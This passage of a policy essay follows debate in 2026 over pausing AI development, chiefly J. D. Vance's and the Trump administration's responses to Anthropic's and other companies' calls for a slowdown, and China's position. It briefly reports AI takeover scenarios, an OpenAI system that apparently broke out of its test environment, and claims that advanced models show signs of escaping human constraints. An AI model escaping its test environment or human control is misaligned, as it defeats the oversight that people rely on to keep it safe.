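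Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A. He worries that it would help China catch up, but thinks it would lower the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance. His objection is the most serious for anyone who shares Vance's concern, because a penalty that nobody will impose would do little to protect America if China kept developing AI.

Another critic complains that the plan explains how to destroy data centres in much more detail than how to settle a dispute. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents shout and threaten until Xi gives in. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" A co-author of the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and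 would welcome a better proposal, but that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. This is probably true once a deal exists, but it does less to persuade a government to sign one that puts its economy at a rival's mercy.

The same critic doubts that China would feel it was losing. America may be eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The author who replied admitted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. America would then have more reason to sign. But both governments need to want a deal at the same time, and neither the critic nor the author explained how that would happen.

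Some opponents see the monitoring as the real danger, since governments could read most of what people ask AI to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the chip rules to governments' long-standing regulation of eggs or milk. The comparison suits factory inspections better than private conversations. On private conversations, the author who answered the critic conceded that Plan A would still work if much more of the world's AI use stayed private.

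Mowshowitz collected objections from both directions. Timothy B. Lee, who doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, found the whole scenario implausible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, called it the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen. But he expected people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers, so he mainly hoped Plan A would frighten leaders into Plan S. The authors take Plan S seriously but think a complete shutdown would be unstable and hard to sell.

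Semafor wrote that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" because world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't expect it to happen either, putting the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. His own estimate of the chance of Plan A rose from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment in July 2026, while his estimate for Plan D fell from 30% to 20%.

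Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until China agrees, and he told Lawfare that he may regret this. Americans want such rules anyway, he said, and Beijing would be more likely to join a system that was already working. Chinese companies also rely heavily on American progress, so slowing America down would slow China too. If he is right, an American president could start regulating before knowing the answer to Vance's question.

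## What Vance and the administration said when a slowdown was proposed in 2026

In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for the industry to slow down, and several rivals agreed. Vance, who had told Douthat that he didn't know whether America could pause, now had an actual proposal to respond to. By then he had already dealt with one AI model that alarmed him.

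### Mythos and the April call

Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. In April 2026, after a White House briefing, Vance spoke by phone to the heads of the biggest AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. He said that models like Mythos could let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to protect. "We all need to work together on this," he told them, according to the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026).

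Vance had described a similar fear to Douthat a year earlier, when he imagined waking up in a world without cybersecurity. The call was about defending against existing models, so it didn't directly concern a pause, but it did push the administration towards regulation. The White House asked Anthropic to hold off on giving more organizations access to Mythos, and it considered an executive order creating a formal oversight process for the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared this oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's process for approving drugs.

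Some of the administration's allies were appalled. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation, said the drug-approval model would upend Trump's pro-growth policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had led the White House's hands-off approach, complained that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". He thought Mythos would not be one if everybody used the new tools to strengthen their security.

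The administration had still changed direction considerably. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to test their models and share the results with the government before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that in May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The administration had earlier removed "safety" from the name of the office that would review them, which had been the AI Safety Institute. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, was pleased to see officials take the danger seriously but thought critics had some reason to fear that the White House would use reviews to punish models it considered "woke".

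In June, Trump signed a weaker order than Hassett's comparison had suggested. It let companies decide whether the government reviewed their new models, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Yet that month the White House also banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because America had no safety law written for AI.

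This ban is better evidence than anything Vance said on Douthat's question of whether the government is capable of a pause. It shows that an administration that is worried enough can block a company's best models, even without a law meant for the purpose. But a pause would also have to stop companies from training new models, and export controls look like a weak legal basis for that. The ban also applied to only one company, so its American competitors could carry on.

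### Vance's doctrine

Vance's own remarks that spring were mostly about how people should use AI. In May he told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines" (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). An army could respect this limit on military use while its country developed AI as fast as possible.

In June, The Atlantic wrote in *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) that it was unclear how his thinking on AI would translate into policy. This lack of clarity was not unusual, at least on jobs. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force.

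During his 2025 visit to Paris, Vance had compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a French hero of the American Revolution. He said both were dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). The comparison implies that what matters most is who controls AI, and that America should make sure it does. It leaves out the central danger in AI 2027, that nobody will control AI.

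By early September, Vance was talking about AI in religious terms. He told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. A burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable, and he called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Lotz points out how different this sounded from the administration's usual enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres. The remarks suggest that his unease about AI went beyond hacking, though they were not about a pause.

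### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay warning that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He didn't think one company acting voluntarily would be enough. He called for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China, Garekar reports.

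Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Altman wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI", which he called unacceptable. He also worried about one person or company using a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, and thought avoiding both dangers meant "walking a narrow middle path". Shortly before, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade".

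Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. "Run as fast as you can," he said at a conference where Amodei had repeated his appeal, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so Huang had a commercial interest too.

### The "Trojan horse"

Reporters asked Vance about this on 14 September. He said that AI had risks and benefits, but that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". He named no company and didn't explain what hidden aim he suspected, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

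When reporters brought up the weekend's calls for a pause, Vance said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly". He then turned to China, as he had with Douthat. He said Trump had consistently described the Chinese as being in a long-term AI race with the United States, and that he wanted America to "do things smartly" but "stay ahead of the curve".

Headlines fairly described this as a rejection of a slowdown, although he never said no. Of his 2026 statements, it is the most direct follow-up to the answer he gave Douthat, and he had become less open to the idea. In 2025 he asked whether China would pause too, but now he took the race as given and didn't mention that China might stop.

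He said more about regulation. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any new rules, so that the rules would last and have real consensus behind them. In Paris he had mostly warned against regulating too much. He also told reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything."

### Trump's refusal and the charge of regulatory capture

Trump was blunter, telling reporters on a trip to Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that America already had one.

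The administration refused because of the lead over China and because it thought the companies had selfish motives. Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI czar, said that Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out newer ones. He also thought the companies were afraid of being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

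Trump was suspicious for almost the opposite reason. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", meaning that their appeal couldn't be genuine. His argument conflicts with Sacks's, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies would be a strange way to protect their position.

Sacks's charge, which Vance had hinted at in Paris, is the stronger one, because rules can favour large companies even if the people asking for them are sincere. But whether they do depends largely on the rules. A limit on the most powerful models would hold back Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, and give everyone behind them time to catch up.

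### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

Vance gave his fullest reply on the All-In Podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), published on 16 September, reports that he asked why people at the frontier of AI were announcing that they had built Frankenstein and proposing "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. He told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," and said that if it was too late to stop, they should build defences against it.

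Vance didn't repeat Sacks's accusation, saying that everyone he knew had told him Amodei was earnest, held the belief deeply and wasn't after regulatory capture. He complained instead that Anthropic's newest models had given the world a "cyber hacking tool", and that companies desperate to defend themselves against it couldn't get the technology they needed.

This complaint is a little awkward for the administration. In the spring, according to Platformer, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Officials feared that wider access would endanger national security. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the government as well, which Anthropic denied. The models and the rules had changed by September, so Vance may have had a different refusal in mind. But a tool that finds weaknesses helps both attackers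 and defenders, so restricting it will always keep it from someone who wants it for protection.

Vance came closest to endorsing a pause when he told companies that believed their own warnings to "stop," though he didn't want the government to make them. This seems to contradict what he had said about China, since a company that stops alone also leaves its rivals free to continue, which is why Amodei had asked for coordination.

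Vance could answer that the two cases are different because if Anthropic stops, other American companies can keep the country ahead. This argument holds as long as only one or two companies take his advice. But by then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said that the danger was serious enough to justify slowing down. If all three stopped, America would have paused unilaterally, or come close to it, which is what Vance had worried about.

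*Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls the vice president's position a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they move beyond Trump. By telling the companies to stop while opposing rules that might make them, Vance offered something to both voters who fear AI and investors. But "act" seems too harsh a word for all his doubts, since he was already worrying about chatbots and cybersecurity in May 2025, long before the companies asked for a slowdown.

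### After the midterm elections

Republicans lost badly in November's congressional elections. On November 25, reporters in Ohio asked Vance about Nvidia, whose board had just reinstated Huang as chief executive after he briefly resigned. Vance said the company's chips were a very important part of America "staying ahead" in an arms race with China. *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales* (Gooding, 2026) prints the phrase as "[Super Intelligence] arms race", but the bracketed words are the reporter's, so the quotation is weak evidence that Vance now saw it as a race to build superintelligence.

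He was talking about export controls, which he expected Huang to take very seriously. He spoke of keeping America's lead, and never of giving up some of it for safety.

On 1 December Vance gave a speech at Samford University in Birmingham, Alabama, that many news outlets treated as a trial run for a presidential campaign. He said that AI could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country". Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama* credits this quotation to reports by Geo News and USA Today. According to Dagens' *JD Vance soft-launches 2028 presidential bid* (2026), he also warned that AI could create extraordinary inequality and said that people in Washington needed to ask "who exactly all of this prosperity is supposed to be for".

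These remarks were about jobs and wealth, the subjects on which Vance had changed most. In Paris he had promised that AI would never replace human beings. Three months later he reassured Douthat with the example of the bank tellers. But at Samford he worried that workers would see little of the gains. That could happen without AI quickly taking over the job market or escaping human control. A government could respond with taxes, benefits or shares in AI companies without slowing the technology.

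In the speech, Vance did ask Congress for regulation, in the form of free-speech protections for the AI era. He said that the people who had created nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, were "extremely secular" and "extremely progressive", and predicted that without such protections the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. He had therefore come to support at least one federal law on AI, but it would govern the output of models without limiting how fast companies could build them.

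Dagens presents the speech as a break with Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the dangers of AI. Geo News' *Vance signals 2028 presidential ambitions, presents himself as Trump's natural successor* (2026) presents it more as a claim to be Trump's successor. Vance had not contradicted Trump's refusal to pause AI development, so there was no break on that issue.

### Would China pause?

Vance's question about China was reasonable in 2025, and by the end of 2026 there was somewhat more evidence about the answer. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the two governments were considering official talks on the risks of AI, according to Ramkumar and colleagues. By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), from the think tank Atlantic Council, adds in the rest of its title that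 readers shouldn't count them out either.

The agenda shows that the leaders could discuss the subject, though it was far from a pause. That makes it harder to defend the assumption that China's answer is already known. Ten weeks later, Vance was still calling the relationship an arms race.

In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

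This is better evidence than Kahl's general point that the Communist Party is obsessed with control, because the party's own journal treats this particular danger as serious. It doesn't show that Beijing would pause. Chinese officials might share the fear and still think it too risky to stop first, which was roughly Vance's position in May 2025. They might also welcome such an essay mainly because it strengthens China's claim to a leading role in global AI governance, and Vance had just ridiculed global governance on a podcast.

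Chinese leaders have to ask the reverse of Vance's question, which is whether America would pause. Their best evidence was Trump's statement that it would not. Each government could then cite the other's behaviour as a reason to continue, even if both would prefer to stop together.

### The companies' conditions

Amodei tried to get around this problem by starting with American companies. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law requiring the leading ones to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would let the government block dangerous training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture.

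Whether America could keep its lead despite the waits depends on how many there are. If its best models are six months ahead of China's, as Kahl estimated in 2025, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of that lead. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would use up all of it, assuming that China kept working at the same speed and America gained no ground in between. America would probably lose less than this, because researchers could keep working with their existing models during a wait. But the waits would come most often when AI was improving fastest, which is also when the race argument is strongest.

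The plan is therefore a bet that America can slow down a little without China's help. It gives an administration that wants to stay ahead an option between racing and stopping. Vance's call for smart regulation that keeps America in front does not obviously rule it out.

Amodei and Vance were closer on a full pause than their September argument suggested. In December, Amodei believed the United States should pause only if China did, and Vance's question to Douthat implied the same condition. But Amodei had asked governments to negotiate with China to find out whether that condition could be met, and Vance had not.
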